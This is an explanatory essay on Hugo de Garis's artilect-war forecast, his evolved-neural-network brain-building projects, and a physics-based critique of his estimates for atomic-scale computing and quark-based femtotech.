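# Hugo de Garis on artilects, femtotech and the war between Cosmists and Terrans

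## De Garis, his brain-building projects and the terms he coined

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). For about twenty years he tried to build what he called artificial brains, which were large assemblies of small neural networks that he evolved by computer instead of designing by hand. During those years he also argued that work like his would lead to machines far more intelligent than people within this century, and that humanity would go to war over whether to build them.

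De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, then worked in the computer industry in Brussels. At forty he went back to university there for a doctorate in AI, which he finished in the early 1990s. After a postdoctoral stay in Tsukuba, he joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, in 1993. He moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in 2000, to Utah State University in 2001, and after 2006 to universities in Wuhan and Xiamen. He retired in 2010 and, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), began recording graduate-level lectures in mathematics and physics for YouTube.

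De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, by his estimate trillions of trillions of times. Cosmists favour building artilects despite the risk that they destroy humanity, while Terrans oppose it because of that risk. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Species dominance is the question of whether humans or artilects should be the most powerful beings on Earth. Gigadeath means billions of deaths, the toll de Garis expects from a major war late this century.

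### From a magazine article to a predicted war

De Garis first published the argument as a doctoral student, in the AI Magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989). He forecast that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two, researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He expected the question of the "dominant species" to take over world politics and called for a world conference on it.

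That May he also wrote a paper for a philosophy journal, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which set out a more specific worry. De Garis (1990) accepted that engineers could build machines that were somewhat intelligent and wholly obedient, but he was troubled by the prospect of a machine that experiments on its own structure and keeps whatever works. He argued that nobody could predict how such a machine would regard people after many rounds of random change, and that any moral code its makers had built in might not survive. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s and asked for a new branch of applied moral philosophy. He already called the two camps "Cosmists" and "Terras", and he foresaw a military conflict between them. He gave no death toll and no third camp, and he suggested that the conflict might be avoided by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build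 their artilects there.

Twelve years later, in the book manuscript *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) strengthened his forecast, calling a major war almost certain and predicting billions of deaths. He added cyborgs, mainly as people with a naive plan for avoiding the conflict. He also shifted his emphasis from self-modification to computing capacity, opening with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), the storage of one bit per atom, and quantum computing. ETC Publications published the finished book in 2005. In March 2008 de Garis took a condensed version, *The Artilect War* (2008), to the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. Cyborgs were a separate camp in this version, with their own section of arguments.

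De Garis's timetable moved later as his forecast became firmer. In 1989 he wrote of a period 20 to 50 years ahead, or 2009 to 2039. In 2001 he expected to live another 30 to 40 years and to die before anyone built a true artilect.

### Evolving a network instead of designing it

De Garis's brain-building work grew out of his doctorate, in which he simulated networks of 16 neurons. Each neuron was connected to all 16, including itself, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as an 8-bit number and joined the numbers into a 2,048-bit string that described the whole network. Then he applied a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It starts with, say, 100 random strings. The computer builds the network each string describes, uses it to control a pair of stick legs on the screen, and measures how far the legs walk. It copies the strings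 that produce long walks, with a few random bit changes and some swapping of segments between parents, and discards the rest. After hundreds of rounds, this process produced networks that could make the legs walk.

De Garis evolved a library of separate networks, which he called modules, to give a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy a range of behaviours. Individual modules made Lizzy walk, turn, peck at food or mate, and others detected signals or switched between behaviours. Each new module slowed the simulation, and with about a dozen it became too slow to run on his Macintosh.

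In 1992 an engineer at George Mason University told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a new string of bits. De Garis saw that a genetic algorithm could treat that string as its chromosome and evolve circuits at electronic speed. He named the idea "evolvable hardware" and regards himself as the father of the field.

CAM-Brain, the project he started at ATR in 1993, needed a medium in which very large numbers of neurons could grow. He chose cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update at each tick of a clock. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. His first version needed 11,000 handwritten rules in two dimensions and, by his count in April 1996, more than 160,000 in three. No chip of the time could hold that many. That year his colleague Felix Gers devised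 a much simpler model, and the American engineer Michael Korkin began building a computer around it, the CAM-Brain Machine. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes roughly the following cycle.

1. The machine starts with a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 blank cells. A chromosome of about 100,000 bits determines where the neurons go and gives every cell six bits of growth instructions, one for each face.
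2. Branches grow out of the neurons from cell to cell. Axons will carry signals away from a neuron and dendrites will bring them in. Growth stops after several hundred ticks, when the branches have filled the space.
3. One-bit pulses then run through the finished network. Wherever an axon has run into a dendrite, the pulse crosses over. Each pulse that reaches a neuron adds one to a counter or subtracts one from it, and when the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires.
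4. The machine compares the network's output with the output the engineer asked for and gives it a score. Poor scorers drop out, good ones leave mutated copies, and the cycle begins again.
5. The engineer saves the best network in memory as a finished module and goes on to the next. Once there are enough modules, human "brain architects" decide which output feeds which input.

De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) use simple arithmetic to make the case for special hardware in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. One module can take 60,000 trials, each with up to 1,000 updates of all 13,824 cells, or about 829 billion cell updates. MIT's CAM-8, the best existing machine for cellular automata, performed 200 million updates a second and needed 69 minutes per module. Ten thousand modules would have taken it some 500 days. The CAM-Brain Machine, with 72 FPGAs, reached 130 billion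 updates a second, which cuts the time per module to between six and seven seconds.

### A billion neurons by 2001

De Garis aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In *CAM-Brain* (1996), he justified the date by extrapolating from progress in electronics. If speed and density both doubled every two years, each would improve 16-fold in eight years, and a 2001 machine would do about 51 billion cell updates a second. A hundred such machines could evolve a billion neurons in two months.

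Korkin's machine was more than twice as fast as that forecast, but it cost $500,000, compared with $40,000 for a CAM-8, and its neuron count fell short. The 2000 technical report lowered the maximum to 40 million. *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis and Korkin, 2002), the last paper on the machine, reports modules of about 1,000 neurons and room for up to 65,000 modules, for a total of up to 75 million neurons. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis called the neuron count "only one order of magnitude off".

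The figure of 75 million neurons is the most the hardware can hold. It allows one neuron per block of 12 cells, so a module of 13,824 cells can hold at most 1,152 neurons, and 65,000 full modules hold 75 million. But de Garis and his colleagues elsewhere put the number of neurons in a grown module at several hundred. The earlier "100,000-neuron artificial brain" of the 1996 paper was a field of neurons whose axons and dendrites de Garis's group had grown on a CAM-8 and printed as a poster of eight square metres. The paper reports no task that these neurons performed.

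In the two-dimensional version, de Garis evolved networks that included a circuit with a constant output, an oscillator (which took a workstation a full day) and a crude retina of 16 cells that reported the speed and direction of a moving line. The sample modules that de Garis and Korkin showed in 2001 came from software simulations. One of them had to trace an arbitrary curve and followed it fairly well, but only for a limited time. On the machine itself, the Starlab team evolved single modules, mainly for recognising simple patterns such as a line moving up or down. De Garis admitted that some modules would not evolve at all and that he had no theory to explain why.

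De Garis never reached the stage of joining modules. He and Korkin planned a robot kitten with 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours, and expected it to be running around the laboratory in about two years. They estimated that each module would need half an hour of an engineer's thought, or 32,000 hours for all 64,000 modules, and de Garis had a small team. Early in 2001 he wrote that he still had no artificial brain to show anyone. Starlab went bankrupt that June, but the 2002 paper, which appeared half a year later, still describes it as building the kitten's brain.

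Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's own account of the collapse online in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The machine kept cutting off the power in Starlab's old building. It worked after a move to a better building, but Starlab had not paid for it in full, and the hardware's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis saw it run for about a month. He supposed that the three machines in Japan and Europe were unused and that the designer might be playing with the fourth. This is one side's account of a dispute over money, but de Garis had every reason to emphasize the machine's achievements, and he claims only that it evolved modules in a few seconds each. Lizzy therefore remains the largest set of cooperating modules in his accounts of this work, with about a dozen modules of at most 16 neurons each and fewer than 200 neurons in total.

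At Utah State, de Garis turned to quantum algorithms and wrote that they would test every possible chromosome at once and make evolution unnecessary. That overstates what a quantum computer can do. A measurement returns only one result, and if a search has no structure to exploit, even the best quantum method needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates. For a 2,048-bit chromosome, that is about 2^1024 steps.

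### The China-Brain Project

In China, de Garis tried the same approach with cheaper parts. His conference paper *The Artilect War* describes a plan at the start of 2008 to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules in four years with 3 million yuan. By October the budget had grown to 10.5 million yuan and the target to between 10,000 and 50,000 modules. About 20 people, eight of them professors, were to give the NAO, a waist-high commercial robot made in France, thousands of pattern detectors and hundreds of behaviours.

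*The China-Brain Project*, a progress report that de Garis, Zhou and colleagues wrote that month, describes individual detectors. The team photographed six people from five angles each. To evolve a detector for one face, they used three pictures of that person and three each of two others, and the detector then responded correctly to new pictures of the same person. Shoe detectors rejected faces about 95% of the time, and face detectors rejected shoes at about the same rate. This was a sensible but very small first test, and the team did not report how often a face detector mistook one person for another. They planned to use the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements, because evolving control for 25 motors looked too hard. They also estimated that a PC could run tens of thousands of modules in real time, but they based this on modules filled with dummy values.

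The software for connecting modules did not yet exist. The team meant to write it in November and then try a "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules, roughly as many as Lizzy had. In the project's last year, *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still described it as a plan to build China's first artificial brain from tens of thousands of modules. De Garis had retired by then, and there is no sign that the brain was ever finished.

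### A Cosmist who warned against Cosmism

De Garis has always been open about being on both sides of his own question. In the 2001 manuscript, he wrote "Publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". For about ten years he had presented both cases without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for asking humanity to take a side when he would not. He then decided that he was a Cosmist at heart. He thought never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", and his stated ultimate goal was for at least part of humanity to build them.

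He also wrote that a pure Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He would be proud to be known as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being remembered as the father of gigadeath horrified him. In 2008 he still described himself as highly ambivalent, like most people in his audiences.

De Garis defended carrying on by arguing that stopping research in 2001 would be premature. He thought near-human intelligence in machines was decades away and that robots would do a great deal of dull and dangerous work in the meantime. He argued that people should hold the debate early, so that they could decide whether to go on once artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than their makers. This defence works only if people can see the threat in time, and in the same passage he allowed that the last stretch might go "perhaps very quickly".

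## The asteroid-sized artificial brain and the limits of physics

De Garis gets "trillions of trillions of times" by dividing a machine's switching rate by the brain's. In the 2008 paper, he gives the brain 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections (synapses) that carry at most about 10 bits a second. That makes 10^16 bit flips (switches of a memory element between 0 and 1) a second. His hand-held machine stores one bit on each of about 10^24 atoms and switches every atom once a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). That makes 10^39 bit flips a second, which he rounds up to 10^40. For an asteroid-sized machine he gives 10^52 without showing the steps. By these figures, the hand-held machine is 10^24 times faster than a brain, and the asteroid-sized one is 10^36 times faster.

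If each atom performs 10^15 flips a second, reaching 10^52 flips a second takes 10^37 atoms. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atoms, so this asteroid would weigh a billion tonnes and measure roughly a kilometre across.

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis's estimate covered only storage. He took an asteroid of 10^40 atoms, again with one bit on each, and supposed that a computer needs a trillion bits to simulate one neuron. A brain of 10^10 neurons then takes up 10^22 bits, so the asteroid has room for 10^18 simulated brains. He treated speed separately, arguing that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. The 2008 figure combines storage and speed, and it compares one atom with one synapse.

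| | 2001 manuscript | 2008 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the asteroid | 10^40 | 10^37 (implied) |
| Bits or atoms per brain | 10^22 | 10^15 |
| Brains that fit | 10^18 | 10^22 |
| Speed advantage | 10^6 | 10^14 |
| Storage × speed | 10^24 | 10^36 |

The later asteroid is a thousand times smaller, but de Garis's estimate of its power is a trillion times higher, only because he changed what he was counting.

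His figure for the brain is reasonable, so if the claim is wrong, it is wrong about the machine. The physicist Seth Lloyd guessed 10^15 bits a second in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001). For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and put the chance that more than 10^21 are necessary at under 10%. An arithmetic operation consists of many bit flips, but this difference in units hardly affects the comparison. Even if a brain needed 10^21 operations a second, each equal to 10,000 flips, the hand-held machine would still be 10^15 times faster. De Garis's 2001 figure for the brain's storage was generous,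 since the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that fewer than 10^15 bits would encode a brain.

### How fast an atom can switch

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one state to a fully distinguishable one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant. To switch in one femtosecond, a system needs an average energy of at least about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, or 1 electronvolt. A chemical bond involves a few electronvolts, so this is a normal amount of energy for an atom.

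Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used the theorem to calculate the maximum computing speed of one kilogram of matter. If all the energy in its mass went into switching, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory would then be a plasma at a billion degrees, and Lloyd did not expect anyone to reach this limit. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each nucleus and flipped by electromagnetic forces, could perform about 10^40 operations a second, the same as de Garis's figure for the hand-held machine. De Garis's figure is therefore far below the limit on speed. Lloyd did point out a practical difficulty with so much memory, which is that reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take thousands of years.

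### Heat and reversible computing

The theorem requires an atom to have that energy, but the atom does not have to lose it at every flip. Whether the machine can exist depends on how much it loses. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit always releases a minimum amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A machine that erased 10^40 bits a second would release at least 3 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it weighed one kilogram, it would release the energy of its own weight in TNT about every 150 femtoseconds. An asteroid-sized machine that erased 10^52 bits a second would release about 75,000 times as much power as the Sun.

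De Garis knew this, and wrote that such circuits would explode. His answer was reversible computing, which erases no information. Most computers rely on gates such as AND, which takes two bits and returns one. If an AND gate returns 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and the machine keeps no record of which. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first bit passes through unchanged. If it is 1, the other two bits swap places, and if it is 0 they stay as they are. The three inputs can therefore be worked out from the three outputs. Setting the third input to 0 makes the third output the AND of the first two inputs, so engineers can build ordinary logic from these gates.

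A reversible computer runs its calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to its starting state. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, worked out this procedure in 1973. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis called heatless computing one of the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century, because he thought it removed any limit on size. Chips are flat because a solid block of circuits would melt. Without heat, engineers could fill a cubic metre, a city or an asteroid with circuits.

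A computer that avoids erasure still produces heat. Changing the voltage in a wire warms the metal, and faster changes warm it more. Earley (2020) concluded in *Engines of Parsimony* that, in general, designers can bring the heat per step as close to zero as they like, but may have to slow the machine down to do it. De Garis wants almost no heat at one flip per femtosecond, which is about as fast as atoms can go.

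By a rough calculation, the hand-held machine could release only enough heat to allow one erasure for every 600 trillion flips. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, takes 3,600 kelvin as the temperature above which molecular matter melts. A ten-centimetre cube glowing at that temperature radiates about 570,000 watts. The Landauer limit rises with temperature, and at 3,600 kelvin this power allows about 1.7 × 10^25 erasures a second. Pumped coolant would increase that number, but not by many powers of ten.

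Error correction alone could use up that allowance. To correct an error, a computer has to erase the record of what went wrong, which, as Lloyd noted, gives off the usual heat. A limit of one erasure per 600 trillion flips would allow each atom at most one error about every 0.6 seconds, provided nothing else in the machine gave off heat. Uncorrected errors spread quickly. Earley cites Bennett's calculation that in an imaginary computer made of perfectly aimed, frictionless billiard balls, the shifting gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions.

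A larger machine is also harder to cool. If its radius is R, its heat grows with its volume, as R³, but its cooling grows with its surface, as R², so the heat per cubic metre has to fall as 1/R. If the heat per step is proportional to speed, the heat per cubic metre grows with the square of the speed, so the speed has to fall as 1/√R. Total computation then grows as R³ divided by √R, or R^2.5. Earley proved that no architecture can do better at a finite temperature. Total computation in an irreversible computer grows only as R², and growth as R³ would require absolute zero.

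De Garis's asteroid has about 10,000 times the radius of his hand-held machine, and his estimate grows 10^12-fold, in proportion to volume. Earley's law allows only a 10^10-fold increase. That would reduce the estimate for the asteroid from 10^52 to 10^50, which hardly matters beside a ratio of 10^36. The weak point is the starting figure of 10^40, because nobody has shown how to switch atoms that fast with so little loss.

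Asteroid-sized computers as such pass this test if they run slowly. Sandberg calculated the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation alone without melting. Its radius is 29 centimetres at the power density of a modern processor and 2 kilometres at that of a human brain. With quantum-dot logic, a proposed technology, the radius is 470 metres at full speed. At 3% of full speed, the technology gives off a thousandth of the heat and the radius rises to 470 kilometres.

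### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

De Garis expected laptop makers to adopt reversible computing to extend battery life. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototypes in the 1990s, but according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), industry saw no need for them while ordinary chips kept improving. Interest returned when components became hard to shrink further and AI began to need large amounts of electricity.

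Vaire Computing, a London company that Hannah Earley co-founded, tested a reversible chip named Ice River in August 2025. The chip uses reversible logic and raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so that some of the energy returns to the power supply on the same chip. The company had said in May that early tests suggested it could halve the electricity many computations need (Kahn, 2025). In the August test, the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its logic consisted of simple adders and shift registers, which the team had deliberately left unoptimised, Earley told eeNews Europe. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, FirstPrinciples reports, and in 2026 the company still said on its website that it believed all computation will be reversible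 within 15 years.

This is real progress, and de Garis saw early why it would matter. But by Earley's estimate, conventional computers use about 10^8 times the Landauer limit per operation, and de Garis's hand-held machine would have to use about 10^14 times less than the limit. A saving of 30% closes very little of that 22-order-of-magnitude gap. Vaire's chips also save energy by working slowly and in large numbers, the opposite of what de Garis had in mind.

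### How far a signal has to travel

De Garis also estimated how fast an asteroid-sized brain could think. A doctorate takes four years, or about 29 million working seconds. A mind with signals a million times faster than ours would finish one in about 30 seconds. If it also spread the work over its 10^18 brain equivalents, de Garis wrote, it would need picoseconds or less.

In 2001 de Garis imagined artificial brains the size of asteroids, up to hundreds of kilometres across. Light takes about 0.3 milliseconds to cross 100 kilometres, while a fast nerve signal crosses a human brain in about 1 millisecond. Signals travelling at the speed of light are about three million times faster than nerve signals, but in a brain 100 kilometres across they have about a million times further to go, so nearly all of the speed advantage disappears.

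Sandberg studied this problem in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a review of what physics allows very large computers to do. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of lecture notes that draws on the review, includes a measure of how closely a computer's parts can work together:

S = size ÷ (time per step × signal speed)

A human brain is 10 centimetres across, takes about a millisecond per step and has signals moving at 100 metres a second, so S = 1. The whole machine can act as one unit when S is low, but at high values distant parts go through many steps before signals pass between them. For a 100-kilometre asteroid with femtosecond steps, S is about 3 × 10^11. Reducing S to 1 would require slowing the asteroid to one step every third of a millisecond, only about three times as fast as a brain. With S = 1, a one-kilometre asteroid could run 300 times as fast as a brain,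 and a brain-sized machine about three million times as fast.

The 30-second claim is therefore fairly plausible for a small machine, at least as far as signal delay goes, but the picosecond claim fails for any task in which one part has to wait for another's result. The asteroid could perhaps complete 10^18 different doctorates in half a minute, but it could not speed up a single doctorate by that factor.

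De Garis also argued that artilects might ignore people because human speech would seem as slow to them as the weathering of rocks seems to us. Sandberg makes the good counterpoint that a large machine can consist of fast units inside slower groups inside a still slower whole. The outside world may seem to move at a comfortable speed to the whole machine, even if it seems frozen to the smallest units.

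The connections also take up space. One design in the 1999 review is a sphere of 9,000 kilometres in which processors and memory fill only an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick, while optical links take up over 99.9% of the volume. An asteroid would need proportionately less wiring, but de Garis uses every atom as a switching bit, which leaves no room for wires, cooling or power.

### The quantum-computing claim

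De Garis thought even these numbers were far too small. He reasoned that an artilect with atomic components would be a quantum computer, and that a quantum computer with N quantum bits (qubits) does 2^N things at once. For an asteroid-sized artilect, N is 10^40, so 2^N has about 3 × 10^39 digits.

Describing the state of N qubits can take 2^N numbers, but measuring them yields only N ordinary bits. Three qubits can be in a combination of all eight states from 000 to 111, with a number attached to each, but a measurement returns only one of those states. Lloyd gives the general rule that m two-state systems have 2^m possible states and can register m bits. The same is true of ordinary memory. Forty bytes have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, but they hold only 320 bits.

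Quantum computers can solve some problems in far fewer steps than ordinary computers. The numbers attached to the states can cancel or reinforce each other, as waves do, and for these problems a programmer can arrange for the wrong answers to cancel. Factoring large numbers is the best-known example. For other problems, such as de Garis's chromosome search, the gain is much smaller. Quantum computers do not perform more steps per second, because Lloyd's ceiling depends only on energy and applies to both kinds of computer, so the 2^N claim adds nothing to de Garis's estimate.

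### From computation to intelligence

Some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough computing power would produce intelligence by itself. He denied this, writing in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10^16 bits a second but were still far from intelligent by human standards. He thought they lacked the right design, and he expected neuroscience to supply it.

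He had two reasons for confidence. The first was that evolution had already produced intelligence. A pregnant woman's food turns into an intelligent, conscious baby, so some arrangement of molecules has these properties, and he thought science could copy it if all else failed. The second was nanotechnology, by which he meant engineering at the scale of molecules. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain from the inside and brain builders to use each discovery immediately. An "intelligence theory" would eventually explain why Einstein was cleverer than most people, and engineers could then plot IQ against the relevant features of the brain and extrapolate.

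The argument from evolution is strong for human-level intelligence, but it provides no estimate of how long the copying will take and no example of a mind far above ours. The argument from the graph is much weaker. IQ ranks people against each other, with 100 as the average, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. A line through the small differences between human brains is also a poor guide to a machine 10^24 times faster. De Garis has a ratio of switching rates but no way to convert it into a ratio of intelligence. Running a poor chess program a trillion times faster will improve its chess but will not give it any other ability.

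Carlsmith makes a related distinction between the hardware needed to run a mind and the hardware needed to produce one. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. De Garis had faced a small version of this problem when he evolved modules for CAM-Brain.

### His forecasts in 2026

De Garis expected Moore's law to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. Laboratories had already done this on a tiny scale by 2000, when Lloyd noted that experimental quantum computers stored information on single atoms and nuclei. In 2017 IBM researchers wrote and read a bit on a single holmium atom, using a scanning tunnelling microscope at a few degrees above absolute zero. But a two-terabyte microSD card, among the densest storage on sale, weighs about a quarter of a gram and still uses a few hundred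 million atoms per bit. Closing that gap would take about 28 more doublings, or more than half a century at one every two years, and further shrinking will be harder than it was in the past.

He also expected nanotechnology to be well established by around 2020, and reported a view that scanners could by then pick out individual synapses in a living brain. Neither has happened, and no molecular robots are exploring anyone's brain. Neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons, but they made it by cutting a dead brain into thousands of slices and photographing them with an electron microscope.

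De Garis's predictions about AI were more accurate. In 2001 he thought near-human machine intelligence was decades away, and predicted that within 20 years machines would talk with people at home and give them endless information. Machines now do this, though they arrived slightly late, and the babysitting robots he also predicted have not arrived. By late 2026 AI systems also do much of the work of professional programmers and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

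They did so without any of the technologies on his list. They run on flat, hot, irreversible silicon chips, and their designers borrowed only the general idea of a neural network from the brain. Developers didn't wait for a theory of intelligence but trained very large networks on text and other data. As Carlsmith describes it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. De Garis was right that raw speed was not enough and that people would have to grow the rest instead of designing it, but he expected to grow it by evolution. He also predicted that nobody would build a true artilect for 30 to 40 years, a period that ends between 2031 and 2041.

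## Femtotech: computing with quarks and nuclear matter

De Garis expected miniaturisation to continue beyond one bit per atom. Nanotechnology works at around 10^-9 metres, the scale of molecules. Femtotech is hypothetical engineering at 10^-15 metres, the scale of the protons and neutrons in an atom's nucleus. In *Femtotech* (2011), de Garis skipped picotechnology, which would work in between, at 10^-12 metres, because nothing of that size exists in nature to build with. An atom is about 10^-10 metres across, and the next smaller thing is the nucleus, which he put at 100,000 times smaller.

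### The trillion-trillion-fold gain

De Garis wrote that femtotech would perform a trillion trillion times better than nanotech, in a Humanity Plus Magazine passage that the blog Ecstadelic quotes. If components are a million times smaller in each direction, a block can hold (10^6)^3 = 10^18 times as many. They are also a million times closer together, so signals between them arrive a million times sooner. Multiplying the two factors gives 10^24, or a trillion trillion.

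This compares blocks of equal size, so most of the gain comes from the femtotech block's far greater mass. A cubic centimetre of water weighs a gram. At nuclear density, the same volume weighs about 230 million tonnes, and its gravity would pull on a person a metre away one and a half times as hard as the Earth does.

Equal weights make a fairer comparison. A cube of water one nanometre across contains about 600 protons and neutrons. If each of them replaced a nanometre-sized component, a kilogram would hold 600 times as many components, or 1,800 times as many if the three quarks in each one counted separately. With signals a million times faster, the gain per kilogram would be a factor of about 10^9. That would still be a huge improvement, but 10^15 times smaller than de Garis's figure. The estimate also assumes that one particle can do the work of a component. Lloyd points out that ordinary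 computers spread each bit over many particles partly because this makes the bit stable and easy to control.

### Early discussions

De Garis had raised the idea online during his years at ATR. Jack Boyce, of Berkeley's physics department, told de Garis that he saw no fundamental reason it should be impossible, but he listed serious practical problems. Atoms in a molecule have fairly definite positions, while a proton in a nucleus spreads over roughly the distance to its neighbours. Engineers would have trouble predicting how their parts would behave, because even the simplest calculations with the strong nuclear force required supercomputers. Protons repel each other, and neutrons have no charge, so an electric field cannot hold them. A correspondent at Edinburgh University added that any tool that touched nuclear matter would stick to it.

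An unsigned message in the same thread, probably from de Garis, conceded that nature might allow very few ways of building with such particles. This frightened the writer, who expected engineers late in this century to feel confined if they could build with nothing smaller than atoms.

In October 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted *Femtotech* to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. He asked whether anyone had run any numbers on femtotech or whether it was "just a neat little word" (Yudkowsky, 2000). He doubted that anyone would build it before machines surpassed people, but thought that the prospect of something wilder would make nanotechnology easier to accept.

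Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Femtotech*, answered that femtotech was so far just a word, which he and others used in a science-fiction setting named Orion's Arm. He had tried to find a use for quark matter and had seen no convincing model of anything as versatile as nanotech. He expected quantum uncertainty to make the parts fuzzy, so designers would need strong forces to hold them in place. Another poster suggested asking the writer Rudy Rucker. Miller (2000), who ran a nanotechnology website, replied that nobody had any idea how to do it. He said control of atoms would be enough for the interesting applications, such as medical cures, but neither he nor the other two offered a calculation.

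Yudkowsky had also predicted that "chromotechnology" would come next, and said he would be really surprised if anyone had done the calculations for it. The word suggests engineering with colour charge, which de Garis proposed eleven years later.

### Red for 1, blue for 0

By 2011 de Garis had retired and no longer needed grants. He thought no American funder would have paid for his research on femtotech. He read textbooks on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, looking for something with two states, to serve as a bit, and some process that could act as the logic gates NOT, AND and OR, from which engineers can build any other logic. He found candidates quickly and believed he was the first person to have looked.

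A proton consists of three quarks and the gluons that hold them together. Each quark has a colour charge, labelled red, green or blue, that is unrelated to visible colour. A gluon has both a colour and an anticolour, so a quark changes colour when it emits or absorbs one. The scheme uses these changes to compute.

1. A red quark stands for 1 and a blue quark for 0.
2. To turn 0 into 1, a blue quark absorbs a red/anti-blue gluon. The anti-blue cancels the blue, and the quark is left red.
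3. To turn 1 into 0, a red quark emits a red/anti-blue gluon. The gluon takes the red away, and the quark becomes blue to balance the anti-blue.

Steps 2 and 3 together make a NOT gate, and de Garis built the other gates from similar emissions and absorptions. A working NOT gate must flip the bit whatever its value, so it needs a supply of gluons for the blue quarks and somewhere to put the gluons from the red ones. A second quark of the opposite colour could do both jobs. The red quark passes its gluon to the blue one and the two swap colours, which at least accounts for the gluons.

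Computing with individual quarks and gluons does not work because of confinement. Quarks and gluons never appear alone, only in combinations with no net colour charge. Strassler (2022) explains in *The Standard Model More Deeply* that physicists can knock an electron out of an atom and study the charged remainder, but cannot do the same with colour. Pulling on a quark takes so much energy that a new quark and antiquark form, and the result is another colourless particle. An engineer therefore can't feed a red quark into a gate or send a gluon down a wire to the next gate.

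Keeping the whole computer inside a proton does not help. A quark there changes colour constantly as it interacts with gluons, so it has no definite colour to read. The colour labels are also arbitrary. Strassler compares them to the x and y axes on a sheet of paper, which can point in any direction, and only facts that stay the same when the axes turn are physically real. In the simplest description of a proton, the three quarks always have three different colours, in a fixed mixture of all six possible arrangements. Every proton has the same mixture, so its colours have only one possible state and cannot store any information. This seems a worse problem than confinement, since better tools would not solve it.

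Switching also takes a lot of energy. Light crosses a femtometre in about 3 × 10^-24 seconds, and by the Margolus–Levitin theorem a component that switches that fast needs about 300 million electronvolts, a third of a proton's rest energy. An atom needs only about 1 electronvolt to switch in a femtosecond, so femtotech would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted the most operations per joule. A proton that absorbs 300 million electronvolts becomes a heavier particle, the delta, which breaks up after about 6 × 10^-24 seconds, or two switching times. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, suggested that femtotech computers might suit the surface of a neutron star, where they would run very fast while using and radiating huge amounts of energy.

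### The ways out

De Garis claimed only that the scheme was possible in principle. He also suggested exploring exotic particles, glueballs (particles made only of gluons) and quark-gluon plasma (a state so hot that quarks and gluons move freely), though none of these lasts long.

| Medium | Status or conditions | Lifetime | Switching times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark-gluon plasma | About 2 × 10^12 kelvin, in collisions of heavy nuclei | About 3 × 10^-23 s | 10 |
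| Glueballs | Several candidates, none certain | About 5 × 10^-24 s | 1 or 2 |
| Longest-lived known tetraquark | Found at CERN in 2021 | About 10^-20 s | A few thousand |

The figures for the plasma follow from *Open quantum system approach to medium-induced gluon radiation* (Benzoni, Arleo and colleagues, 2026). The plasma is the only one of the three in which colour is not confined inside a colour-neutral particle. But its heat gives each particle roughly 200 million electronvolts, nearly as much as a switch needs, so bits would flip at random. The tetraquark, a particle of two quarks and two antiquarks, lasts longest but is colourless, like a proton.

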